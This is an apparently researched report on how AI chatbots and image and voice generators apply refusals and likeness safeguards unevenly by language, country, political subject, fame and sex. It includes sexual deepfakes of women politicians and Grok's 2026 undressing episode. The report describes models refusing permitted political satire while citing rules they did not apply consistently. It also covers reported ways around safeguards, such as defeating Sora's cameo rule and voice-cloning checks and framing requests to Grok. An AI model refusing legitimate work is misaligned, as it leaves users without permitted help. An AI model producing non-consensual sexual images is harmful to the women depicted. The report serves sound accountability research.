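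The paper's abstract illustrates differences between locations with the gap between German and Zulu, which is a difference between languages. The evidence for an effect of location is weaker. Russia had the highest moderation rate of any location (33.0%, against an average of 29.8%), but companies don't offer every model in every country. Of the eight models that the researchers reached over the internet, only three worked from Russia, three from China and one from Iran or Cuba. The three available in Russia included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest moderation rate of any model (38.4%), but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest (20.6%). Russia could therefore have a high average even if no model's responses depended on where a request came from.

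Comparing locations for a single model avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of the prompts about German politics when they were sent from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. However, the researchers picked out this difference as one of the most extreme. They also sent each prompt only once, and up to half of the prompts in each set were drawn at random and may have differed between locations. The result justifies testing Gemini again from India, but it doesn't establish that Indian users generally get more refusals.

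### Flyers and limericks about governments

The subject of a request can matter even when the language and location stay the same. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) comes from the Oversight Board, a body of experts that rules on what Facebook, Instagram and Threads should allow. In March 2026, researchers asked ten models from six companies to make a protest flyer criticising a government or leader, and to write a satirical limerick about the same target. They sent every request in English from an internet address in Australia and repeated each one five times.

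The requests covered ten places, five of which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the five restrictive places and 14% of those about the five permissive ones. The table gives the rates for eight of the ten models.

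| Refusals of flyers and limericks (%) | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.63 times as high for restrictive places (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.10). The two averages alone would give a ratio of about 3.2. The Board's estimate is higher because it accounts for some models refusing far more than others, instead of pooling them all. The interval is wide because there were only ten places, but even its lower end would be a substantial difference.

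Some refusals cited rules that the model didn't follow consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles, but none about Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. When it refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president, it claimed it couldn't make such material about any political figure, "regardless of country".

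Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, whose trustees are separate from the company, and one of the ten models was Meta's. The Board states that Meta had no role in the research. Tang (2026) reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that AI companies did not immediately reply to the Associated Press's questions about the findings.

### Why do models refuse to criticise some governments?

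The Oversight Board says that it could not determine the cause, but its results and those of other studies make some explanations more likely than others.

The Board's results count against the explanation that a filter is simply reacting to the names of countries or leaders. Such a filter should block other requests about them too, but when the Board's researchers asked for yes-or-no opinions about the same governments, the models declined 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive places. They also refused requests for content justifying or satirising violence at almost the same rate, 94% for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. The Board had turned off the cloud providers' additional filters, so any reaction to names would have to come from the models themselves. *PowerBench* also counts against this explanation, because reversing which party was on the American side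 and which on the Chinese side changed the overall refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

DeepSeek's own service may be an exception. Lipphardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek moderated 41% of prompts about religion in China on the company's servers, but about 24% when they ran the same version of the model themselves. This suggests that the company adds a filter or instructions on its servers. The Board accessed DeepSeek's models through Google's cloud, so its results wouldn't reflect either one.

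Caution about the user's safety fits the Board's results better. A protest flyer could get someone arrested in Thailand, and models generally refused flyers more often than limericks. When models advised against protesting against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. A model's explanation doesn't reliably show why it gave an answer, but the difference is large.

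The wording of the flyer request probably encouraged this caution, because it began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned and didn't place the user in Australia. The Board warns that models might be less likely to help a demonstrator in Brisbane criticise events in China, but none of its requests described such a person. The limerick requests are a fairer test of whether foreign speech laws affect users elsewhere, because they didn't mention a protest.

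Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Caution about arrest doesn't easily explain this gap, because Taiwan strongly protects free speech. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a generally sensitive subject. The Board's Taiwan figures for several other models are inconsistent with the rest of its report, apparently because some rows are labeled with the wrong model, but its figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are consistent.

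Legal risk to the company is a stronger explanation for Chinese developers. China's 2023 rules forbid AI services from producing content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and many services must pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, while the other five refused at most 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't just more cautious about everything. The language of the question also mattered, but much less than the developer's country. Pan and Xu note that their comparison can't prove regulation caused the difference.

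The evidence that American companies' refusals reflect a deliberate legal policy is weak. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the Board's requests about restrictive places, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A company-wide policy should have affected both.

The remaining explanation is that governments shape the text that models learn from. The best evidence is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which measured how favourable answers were to a government rather than how often models refused. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then had nine research assistants compare the answers without knowing which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they chose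 it about half the time, as they would by guessing.

The researchers also traced how this could happen. In a large public collection of training text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents overlapped heavily with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. When the researchers trained a small open model on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Across 37 countries, the less free the press was, the more favourable to the government answers in the national language tended to be, compared with answers in English.

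The models in the *Nature* paper are now obsolete, but the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analyses on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

This mechanism doesn't readily explain the Board's refusals. Its effect is strongest in the language of the state media, whereas the Board used only English. The models it tested were also more likely to tell users to support permissive governments than restrictive ones, which isn't what training on state propaganda would produce. And if text from the web were enough to cause the refusals, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash would probably have refused some requests too. State media may change models' answers more than it causes refusals. Someone who asks about their government in Turkmen may get a fluent reply that flatters the government,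 which a count of refusals would record as normal help.

### What a single safety rate hides

An overall refusal rate can hide the fact that one group gets both more unsafe answers and more needless refusals, as the earlier example of Language B showed. The same person can also run into both problems on different subjects. Someone writing in Thai might get dangerous advice about drugs because refusal training carried over poorly to Thai, then be refused a limerick about the king because the model treats the subject as sensitive.

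The moderation rates for Zulu and German could hide such a pattern, because they combine prompts that a model should refuse with prompts it should answer. If half the prompts in a set are harmful, a moderation rate of 34% could mean that the model blocked 64% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the legitimate ones, or that it blocked 34% of each. The second case would be much worse for users on both counts.

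Testing only harmful requests avoids this mixing but doesn't measure over-refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested how often four small open models refused 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both refused all of them in English, but in Somali Llama refused 7% and Gemma refused 60%. Gemma looks far safer for Somali speakers, but it might also refuse a large share of their harmless questions. A test like this would have given the top score to the open model that refused every harmful Hausa prompt but was also unhelpful on three quarters of the harmless ones.

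## Do image and voice generators protect famous people better than others?

A safeguard usually has to recognise a real person before it can stop a generator from imitating them, and famous people are easier to recognise. In 2024, some image and voice generators blocked imitations of presidential candidates but allowed imitations of other politicians. However, the companies seem to have chosen whom to protect more by election and country than by fame. OpenAI and Google have since loosened their rules on depicting public figures. The main tests covered only well-known people, so they don't measure the gap in protection between a president and a town councillor.

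### How does a generator recognise someone it shouldn't imitate?

The simplest method is name matching, which blocks any request containing a name on the protected-person list. Requests naming someone who isn't on the list, such as the Kenyan county candidate, go through. Adding every candidate in every county would block many harmless requests, because many candidates share their names with thousands of other people.

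Prompt rewriting removes names from requests without needing a list of names, but it can miss an unfamiliar name and pass it to the image model, though that model may not be able to depict the person accurately.

Face and voice comparison software typically turns the face or voice in an uploaded photograph or recording into a series of numbers, then measures how close they are to the stored numbers for each protected person. If the match is close enough, the software blocks the request, whatever language it is in and even if the user gives no name. Someone who isn't on the list of protected people has no stored numbers to match, so loosening the threshold wouldn't help her. It would also block more uploads of people who merely look or sound like a celebrity.

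With an opt-out form, the people depicted decide who goes on the list. OpenAI chose this approach in March 2025, when it gave ChatGPT a new image generator. According to the system card, quoted in Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation*, OpenAI would not block pictures of adult public figures at launch. Instead, anyone the model could depict would be able to opt out. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, wrote that the company didn't want to judge who was "important enough" to protect, according to the technology site BGR. The same rule applies to everyone, but users can make pictures of a person until she finds out that the model can depict her and fills in the form. Both steps are easier for a celebrity with lawyers than for a first-time candidate.

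An opt-in rule protects people by default, even if nobody has put them on a list. OpenAI used one for Sora, the video app it launched in autumn 2025. Users could record a "cameo" of themselves for others to put in videos, and the app would not show a real person without one, according to *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. A company that detects deepfakes got around the rule and made some on Sora within a day of its release.

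OpenAI still had to enforce the opt-in rule for people its software didn't recognise. According to its *Sora 2 System Card*, one measure was to restrict all video uploads and uploads of images that showed a photorealistic person. The software then only has to detect that an image contains a person, so this measure can protect a councillor as well as it protects a president.

### Which politicians did generators block in 2024?

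The most detailed test covers the 2024 US presidential election. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, started with headlines from 31 news sites, some reputable and some not. They chose eight politicians:

- Donald Trump and J.D. Vance, the Republican candidates for president and vice-president
- Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president
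- Joe Biden, the sitting president
- Tim Walz, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear, who were then the favourites to be Harris's running mate (she chose Walz)

The researchers took 25 headlines for each politician and had GPT-4o turn each one into a request for a photograph, then reword that request to make a second version. They sent the resulting 400 requests to three image generators every week for 18 weeks, from early August to the end of November.

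| Generator | Blocked, out of 7,200 requests | Share blocked (%) | Did it remove names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's DALL·E 3 | 1,227 | 17.0 | Yes, nearly all |
| Stability AI's Stable Image Core | 1,063 | 14.8 | No sign of it |
| StarryAI | 0 | 0 | No sign of it |

OpenAI and Stability AI blocked similar numbers of requests, but in very different ways. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, about two weeks before the election, when its block rate jumped to roughly 64%. The rate stayed high until two weeks after the vote. The company never announced the change, according to Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, a summary from the researchers' own university.

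After the jump, Stability AI blocked 96% of requests about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about the other leaders.

This looks like the work of a protected-person list, and being on the ballot seems to have mattered more than being well known. In the last week of October, Walz had the highest block rate of the eight, even though news sites had written so little about him before August that the researchers couldn't find 25 headlines and had to adapt some about Harris. Biden was president at the time, but he was in the less protected group, and his block rate was lower than that of Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania.

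The 31.5% may even overstate how well Stability AI protected the other four. Some requests about them also named someone on a ticket, such as one in which Kelly criticises Trump at a party dinner. If Stability AI blocked that request because of Trump's name, the block doesn't show that Kelly had any protection of his own.

OpenAI blocked requests for people on the tickets and for the others at almost the same rate, 14.5% and 14%. Both figures are below the company's overall rate of 17%, so they must leave out some of its requests. OpenAI's blocking was also inconsistent. When it blocked one version of a request, it blocked the other version only 25% of the time, compared with about 17% if blocking were random and 96% for Stability AI.

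OpenAI's protection came mostly from rewriting requests. Every original request named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten ones did. A request for a photograph of Walz on the campaign trail, for instance, became a request for one of "a Caucasian male politician". Most of the remaining names were in phrases like "a man named Vance", where the language model had apparently treated Vance as a first name. Rewriting can protect people whom a company would never think to list, as long as the model recognises their names or removes every name.

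These requests came from ordinary news, and many described harmless scenes, such as Walz meeting a crowd, so blocking them wasn't always the right response. The study therefore measured how freely each generator would depict a politician, not how often it would help someone do harm.

All eight politicians were nationally known Americans, so the study can't show how the same generators would have treated a mayor. It also offers very little evidence about women in politics, because only one of the eight was a woman. Greene and colleagues suggest comparing high-profile people with lesser-known ones in future research.

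There is a reasonable case for protecting presidential candidates first, because a short list of names can stop a very large number of attempts. Greene and colleagues note that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests to depict people on the two tickets in the month before the election. A list of every council candidate in the country would be far longer and might stop few attempts per name.

Other tests from 2024 also suggest that companies concentrated on the best-known candidates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a British non-profit, found that only some image generators produced misleading pictures of candidates when asked. The generators more often produced voting disinformation, such as misleading pictures of anonymous voters and ballots. In an August 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Midjourney blocked every request for a picture of Biden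 or Trump. *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025), a later NewsGuard report, mentions this result.

### How have the rules changed since 2024?

OpenAI's opt-out form replaced a much stricter promise, made in January 2024, that DALL·E would decline to depict real people, "including candidates". Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that before the 2024 European elections, two of the largest providers weren't following safeguards they had recently announced.

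By October 2025, the generators' rules varied widely. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. The table gives the results for five of the generators, as reported by the Columbia Journalism Review.

| Generator | People it would show at a protest |
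|---|---|
| Sora | Nobody, unless they had recorded a cameo |
| ChatGPT | About half, including Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York |
| Gemini | At least Biden, Trump, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo |
| Meta AI | Everyone except Taylor Swift |
| Grok | Everyone |

Fame alone doesn't explain who was protected. Meta AI refused to show Swift but not Biden, a former president. ChatGPT refused to show about half of the fifteen people but showed the sitting vice-president and the previous one. Some of the people it refused to show may have opted out. The test used one fairly harmless scene and included no obscure people for comparison, so it is better evidence of differences between companies than of a gap between famous people and others.

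Gemini had been one of the most restrictive generators in the Tow Center's tests until Google released a new image model that month. In November, Google followed that model with Nano Banana Pro. Chomnalez and Rubinson asked it for pictures supporting 30 false claims, and it made all 30 on the first attempt. Nine requests involved public figures, including Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. If Google now treats famous and obscure people more equally, it is because famous people have lost protection. The gap between languages in Copilot's election block narrowed in the same way, when English speakers lost most of their protection.

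OpenAI's safeguards may have weakened too. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published in late October, reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about US midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In a 2024 test based on 20 false news stories, NewsGuard had obtained misleading images from DALL·E only twice (10%), compared with nine times from Midjourney and 16 from Grok. The two tests used different claims, so the rise from 10% to 80% does not measure exactly how much OpenAI's safeguards weakened, but it is large and fits the company's change of policy.

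The 80% figure combines all the candidates, so it can't show whether a party leader in the Senate was better protected than a first-time candidate. OpenAI's published election rules don't distinguish between them either. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) states that ChatGPT now produces cartoon-style pictures when a request depicts election interference or might discourage people from voting. This is presumably why Ahmed and colleagues got cartoons in the Brennan Center's October test, which used scenes without named people. OpenAI also bans mass-produced campaign messages for or against a candidate, but the page gives no general rule on realistic pictures of named candidates. A request for a fake photograph of a candidate taking a bribe would produce a cartoon only if OpenAI's software classed it as election interference.

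The figure may already be out of date, because OpenAI released another image model a week after NewsGuard published it (OpenAI, *Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026).

### Whose voices can people clone?

For voices, a politician's country has mattered at least as much as fame. In spring 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six widely available tools. Only ElevenLabs' tool blocked any of the voices, according to *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (Huo, 2024), a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

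| Politician | Position at the time | Did ElevenLabs block the voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | US president | Yes |
| Kamala Harris | US vice-president | Yes |
| Donald Trump | Former US president | Yes |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister | Yes |
| Keir Starmer | UK opposition leader | Yes |
| Emmanuel Macron | President of France | No |
| Ursula von der Leyen | President of the European Commission | No |
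| Thierry Breton | European commissioner | No |

Macron had led a large country for seven years, so he was probably no less famous than Starmer. The pattern matches ElevenLabs' description that year of its protected-person list, which it calls "no-go voices". The company said the list covered candidates in presidential and prime-ministerial elections, starting with those in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that it was working to add other languages and elections.

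The other five tools cloned all eight voices. Three of them required a recording of the speaker reading a set statement, which rules out using an old speech. This check doesn't depend on a list of protected people, so it should protect everyone, but the researchers got around it for all eight politicians. Callum Hood, the Center's head of research, said weak tools make the stronger ones more vulnerable.

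ElevenLabs now describes a much broader list in *Strengthening and protecting elections*, published in 2026. The list covers high-risk people "such as public officials, political candidates, celebrities, and other widely recognized figures", so the 2024 result for Macron may no longer hold. A candidate for a Kenyan county assembly fits this description, but the company doesn't promise to list every candidate in every election. It extends the list in response to current events, user reports, outside intelligence and its own monitoring, including when new election campaigns begin. This probably favours people already in the news.

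Language may also still limit the list. ElevenLabs' undated help page *What are No-Go Voices?* says the company is working to expand the safeguard to other languages. The page describes the people covered as "prominent public figures", which is narrower than the 2026 description.

ElevenLabs also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on fame, called Voice CAPTCHA. It requires the user to read a newly generated script aloud, then compares that live recording with the uploaded voice sample. If the voices don't match, the user is presumably trying to clone someone else's. The software doesn't need to identify that person, so a councillor gets the same protection as a president wherever ElevenLabs applies the check.

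Obscurity gives people very little protection from voice cloning, because the user supplies a recording of the voice and the tool doesn't need to have learned it beforehand. A recording of a council meeting posted online could be enough to clone a speaker's voice.

### Are obscure people harder to imitate in pictures?

An image generator that receives only a name has to draw the face from what it learned in training. Its training data probably includes thousands of captioned photographs of any recent US president, but few or none of a woman running for county office. If the generator accepts a request for a picture of her, it will probably draw someone who looks nothing like her, which gives her some protection that no company planned.

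Recently famous people can benefit too. In the Tow Center's test, Grok and Meta AI both generated pictures of Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, but got his appearance wrong. He had been little known until earlier that year, so the models had probably been trained on few pictures of him. The effect isn't reliable, however. ChatGPT made pictures of all the mayoral candidates, and CJR mentions no problem with its likeness of Mamdani.

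A generator may also default to the faces that appear most often in its training data. In August 2024, X's image generator was asked for a picture of the current US president and produced what appeared to be Trump, although Biden was in office, according to Michigan Public's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024).

A fake can do harm even if it's a poor likeness. Most voters would notice if a picture of Trump showed the wrong man, but voters who have never seen a county candidate can't tell that a supposed picture of her shows someone else, especially if the caption gives her name.

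Generators that can search the web may also find information about obscure people that wasn't in their training data. When Chomnalez and Rubinson asked Nano Banana Pro for a fake social media post by the head of Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain, without naming her, the generator added her name, apparently after looking it up. It found only a name in this case, but a generator that could also look up photographs would no longer need to have learned a person's face in training.

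### What changes when the user uploads a photograph?

Many image generators let users upload a photograph and ask for changes to it. The generator can then copy the person's face from the photograph, even if that person wasn't in its training data. A single portrait from the candidate's campaign website may be enough. The user doesn't have to name her either, and name matching and prompt rewriting don't work without a name in the prompt.

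The chance of getting a recognisable fake depends on both the guardrail and the generator's ability to produce a likeness:

P(recognisable fake) = P(request accepted) × P(recognisable likeness | request accepted)

In an invented example, a company checks names in written requests and faces in uploaded photographs against two lists. This blocks 96% of attempts to depict the president, but a county candidate isn't on either list.

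| Invented figures | Request accepted (%) | Recognisable if accepted (%) | Recognisable fake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, name only | 4 | 95 | 3.8 |
| County candidate, name only | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| President, with photograph | 4 | 95 | 3.8 |
| County candidate, with photograph | 100 | 90 | 90 |

With only a name, the president and the candidate are almost equally hard to fake, even though only the president has a guardrail. With a photograph, the candidate is more than twenty times as easy to fake as the president. Tests that use only names, like those by Greene and colleagues and the Tow Center, can therefore miss most of the difference in protection between famous and obscure people.

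Image generators are also getting better at preserving a person's likeness. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises that the September model is "better at preserving the subjects in your reference photos". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, users can change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of the original details. This is as useful for faking a picture of a candidate in a room she has never entered as it is for improving the background of a family photograph. When OpenAI released the previous version in April, it acknowledged that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes without safeguards.

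OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the system card for the April version, describes filters that check the written request, any uploaded image and the finished picture. Such filters can catch some kinds of harm without identifying the person in the picture. Nudity, for example, is visible whether or not the person is famous, so a sexual deepfake of an unknown woman need not be harder to detect than one of a celebrity. But a picture of a woman accepting an envelope looks harmless if the filter can't identify her.

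## How well are women politicians protected from sexual deepfakes?

How well women politicians are protected from sexual deepfakes depends mostly on the tool used to make them. When journalists tested chatbots in 2026, ChatGPT and Meta AI refused to make such images, while Grok often made them. "Nudifier" apps, which are built to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, have no guardrails. A generator could in principle protect a town councillor as well as a prime minister, because a nudity filter doesn't need to identify anyone. Fame seems to matter more after someone posts a fake, because platforms are more likely to hear about pictures of well-known women.

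### How many European politicians appear on deepfake sites?

The largest count comes from *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), a study from Agora Digitale Transformation, a think tank in Berlin. In July 2026, Shultz looked for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments, from all 27 EU countries, on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities or covert photographs of women. The search found 138 women and nine men "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. That is 7.3% of the women and 0.2% of the men, according to Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*.

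Shultz used a Google tool that searches only a chosen list of sites, and sorted the matches into six categories without downloading any images. Only 36 of the 160 sites produced a match. As a check, Shultz searched for 100 invented names. Seven happened to belong to real adult performers, and the rest produced no matches, so the sites don't seem to create pages for just any name. A politician who shares a name with a performer could still cause a false match if nobody noticed.

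Shultz found live fake images or videos of only 38 of the 147 politicians "associated with" sexual deepfakes, according to *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026). Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search records, so at least 37 of the 38 were women, or about 2% of the women in the audit. Many of the others appeared on what Shultz calls gateways, which are pages with a politician's biography and ordinary photographs next to a link to a nudifier app. Some of these pages also included ratings of the women's bodies, according to *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

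In *Targeted and Ignored*, a follow-up on the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 sites for all 720 members in late September and found 46 women and four men. The table breaks down the results, and one politician can appear in several rows.

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| A live sexual deepfake | 8 |
| A page about the member that links to a nudifier | 22 |
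| Another page naming the member, or a request for fakes | 11 |
| A search record whose page is no longer findable | 37 |
| A search record from a site known to have been removed | 26 |

The 46 women are about one in six of the women in the European Parliament, and the eight women with a live deepfake are about 3%. No men had one. The first three rows can account for at most 41 of the 50 members, so at least nine had only leftover records. Some of those records may never have led to a fake, since sites sometimes use politicians' names just to attract visitors from search engines.

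The wider measure is still useful, because a gateway page invites visitors to make a fake and even an empty search record can damage someone's reputation. But it is a poor basis for comparing the two audits. By that measure, the share of women affected more than doubled, from 7.3% in the national parliaments to about 17% in the European one, while the share with a live deepfake rose from about 2% to 3%. The second audit also searched 40 more sites.

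### How much more often do women appear than men?

Shultz estimates that women are 33 times as likely as men to be exposed, after adjusting for age, political leaning, whether the country has a deepfake law, whether the politician has held cabinet or party leadership posts, and whether their name suggests a migrant background. Without such adjustments, a gap between the sexes might be due to something else. For example, if women in parliament were younger on average and people mostly made fakes of younger politicians, women would appear in fakes more often even if their sex made no difference.

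The adjustments changed very little. Judging from the percentages, the audit covered about 1,890 women and 3,980 men, whose unadjusted rates already differ by a factor of about 32. That figure is uncertain because it depends on only nine men. Three more men would have lowered the ratio to about 24, and three fewer would have raised it to about 48, but the gap would be very large in either case.

In 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a Washington think tank, found a similar pattern in the US Congress. Its researchers searched 11 deepfake sites and found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual deepfakes of 25 women and one man, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*. Nearly 16% of the women in Congress were affected. The study estimated that women's risk was 70 times men's, but finding a second man would have roughly halved that figure,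 so it doesn't show that the gap is wider in the United States than in Europe. The two counts also aren't fully independent, because Shultz is the American Sunlight Project's lead researcher too.

Counts of fakes found online, such as these, can't show how often guardrails failed, and the researchers didn't know which tools people had used. If most of the fakes came from tools that accept every request, the gap between women and men mainly reflects whom people choose to target. The tools may also widen the gap, because many nudifier apps don't work on pictures of men.

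### Do prominence and deepfake laws make a difference?

Among the women in the EU audit, cabinet ministers and party leaders were substantially more likely to appear on the sites than their junior colleagues. The audit therefore does not suggest that people target obscure politicians more. Some of this difference may come from the method, since sites seeking visitors have more reason to put a minister's name on a page than an unknown member's. The audit covered only members of national parliaments, so it has no data on mayors or councillors.

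This finding concerns exposure rather than protection, so obscure women could still have a harder time getting a fake removed.

*Who Gets Deepfaked?* found no lower exposure in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes, which Shultz blames on poor enforcement. But Shultz's earlier blog post of the same name describes a preliminary study of about 2,200 politicians in eight democracies, in which politicians were less likely to appear on deepfake sites if their country had an explicit law. Seniority made little difference in that study.

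The newer audit deserves more weight because it covered 27 countries and 160 sites, compared with eight countries and about two dozen sites in the older study. But neither study can show what effect a law has. Italy's law dates only from October 2025, so some of the pictures may be older than the law. The people who make fakes of Italian politicians, and the sites that host the fakes, may also be outside Italy.

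### Women politicians outside Europe and the United States

No comparable count exists for South Asia, Africa or Latin America, but there are many individual cases. *Fact check* (Wesolowski and Ali, 2026) names Azma Bukhari in Pakistan and Claudia Sheinbaum, the president of Mexico, among the politicians depicted in sexual deepfakes. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a ruling on two pictures posted on Meta's platforms, also refers to reports from Bangladesh, Pakistan and Ukraine.

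Filters that look for nudity can miss pictures that are harmful in some cultures. In a case from Bangladesh, someone made a deepfake of a woman politician in a bikini. Witness, a human rights organisation, told the Board that such a picture could be particularly harmful in Bangladesh, though it might not break the rules elsewhere. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* describes people using xAI's chatbot to "unveil" Muslim women. A picture of a woman with her hair uncovered would pass any ordinary nudity filter.

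An altered picture can have severe consequences even when nobody in it is undressed. In Pakistan's Kohistan region, an 18-year-old woman's father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man spread online. A company that applies the same definition of sexual content in every country could therefore still protect women much less in some of them.

### What did Grok make, and what did xAI change?

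In the first days of 2026, users of the social network X replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a statistical model and a broader definition that included men and children, and estimated just over three million, or 65%.

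Both figures cover sexualised images in general, so they probably include some that weren't sexual deepfakes of real people. Even so, The New York Times found that Grok produced more non-consensual images in a few days than other websites had in their collections of sexualised deepfakes. A mainstream generator with weak guardrails can therefore do harm on a larger scale than specialised sites do.

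xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to limit image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) reported that this left the tool available to anyone who paid, although they would in theory be easier to identify. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing", and that this applied to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

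Reuters reported that the new limits covered public posts on X, with further restrictions in unspecified places "where such content is illegal", but Grok also had its own app and website. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that, after the announcement, a researcher got Grok's website to put a bikini on a person who appeared to be a woman, and journalists used Grok to remove the clothes from pictures of two men.

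Reuters ran the most systematic test. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs and asked for sexualised versions. Malwarebytes, a security company, summarises the results:

| Reuters test of Grok | Requests | Sexualised images | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 55 | 45 | 82 |
| Second round, five days later | 43 | 29 | 67 |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. But the flood of public images had largely stopped, so X's limits had some effect on what other people saw.

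OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused the same requests, so technical limits are unlikely to explain Grok's failures. xAI had chosen a more permissive approach, including a "spicy" mode for adult content.

### Did Grok stop undressing women but not men?

In early February, several news sites reported that Grok would no longer undress women but would still undress men. The claim goes back to a reporter for The Verge, who uploaded photographs of himself and found that Grok rarely refused his requests. His test is good evidence that Grok would still undress at least one man, but it doesn't show whether Grok had stopped undressing women, because he didn't try the same requests on pictures of them.

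Engadget's headline, *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), left it uncertain whether Grok had stopped undressing women. ProPakistani's headline, *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026), stated that it had, though the article says only that Grok had stopped "in some cases".

Grok didn't reliably protect women, though it may well have become stricter about them than about men for a while, since most of the public outcry concerned women. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of well-known women among the public creations on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. One of the women was Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, among the most famous members of Congress, so if Grok had a protected-person list,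 it didn't protect her.

Researchers told WIRED that new filters seemed to have reduced the number of "undressing" images of real people. Much of what WIRED found was different, such as videos of partly clothed women trapped in a giant's fist. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked requests like these, while Gemini refused one and accepted another.

Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI broke the country's privacy law by launching the tool without adequate safeguards, and that the company still hadn't shown that its later safeguards worked. The images on Grok's website disappeared after WIRED asked about them.

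### Tools with no guardrails

A nudifier app that accepts every request has no coverage gap between famous and obscure women, but only because it protects neither.

Tools for making sexual deepfakes are easy to find. Shultz cites July 2026 work by AI Forensics, which found that the most-used image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, undressed people immediately on request. An estimated 95% of the attempts to sexualise someone targeted women. In the EU audit, Shultz found a downloadable model on the same site made to imitate a specific politician.

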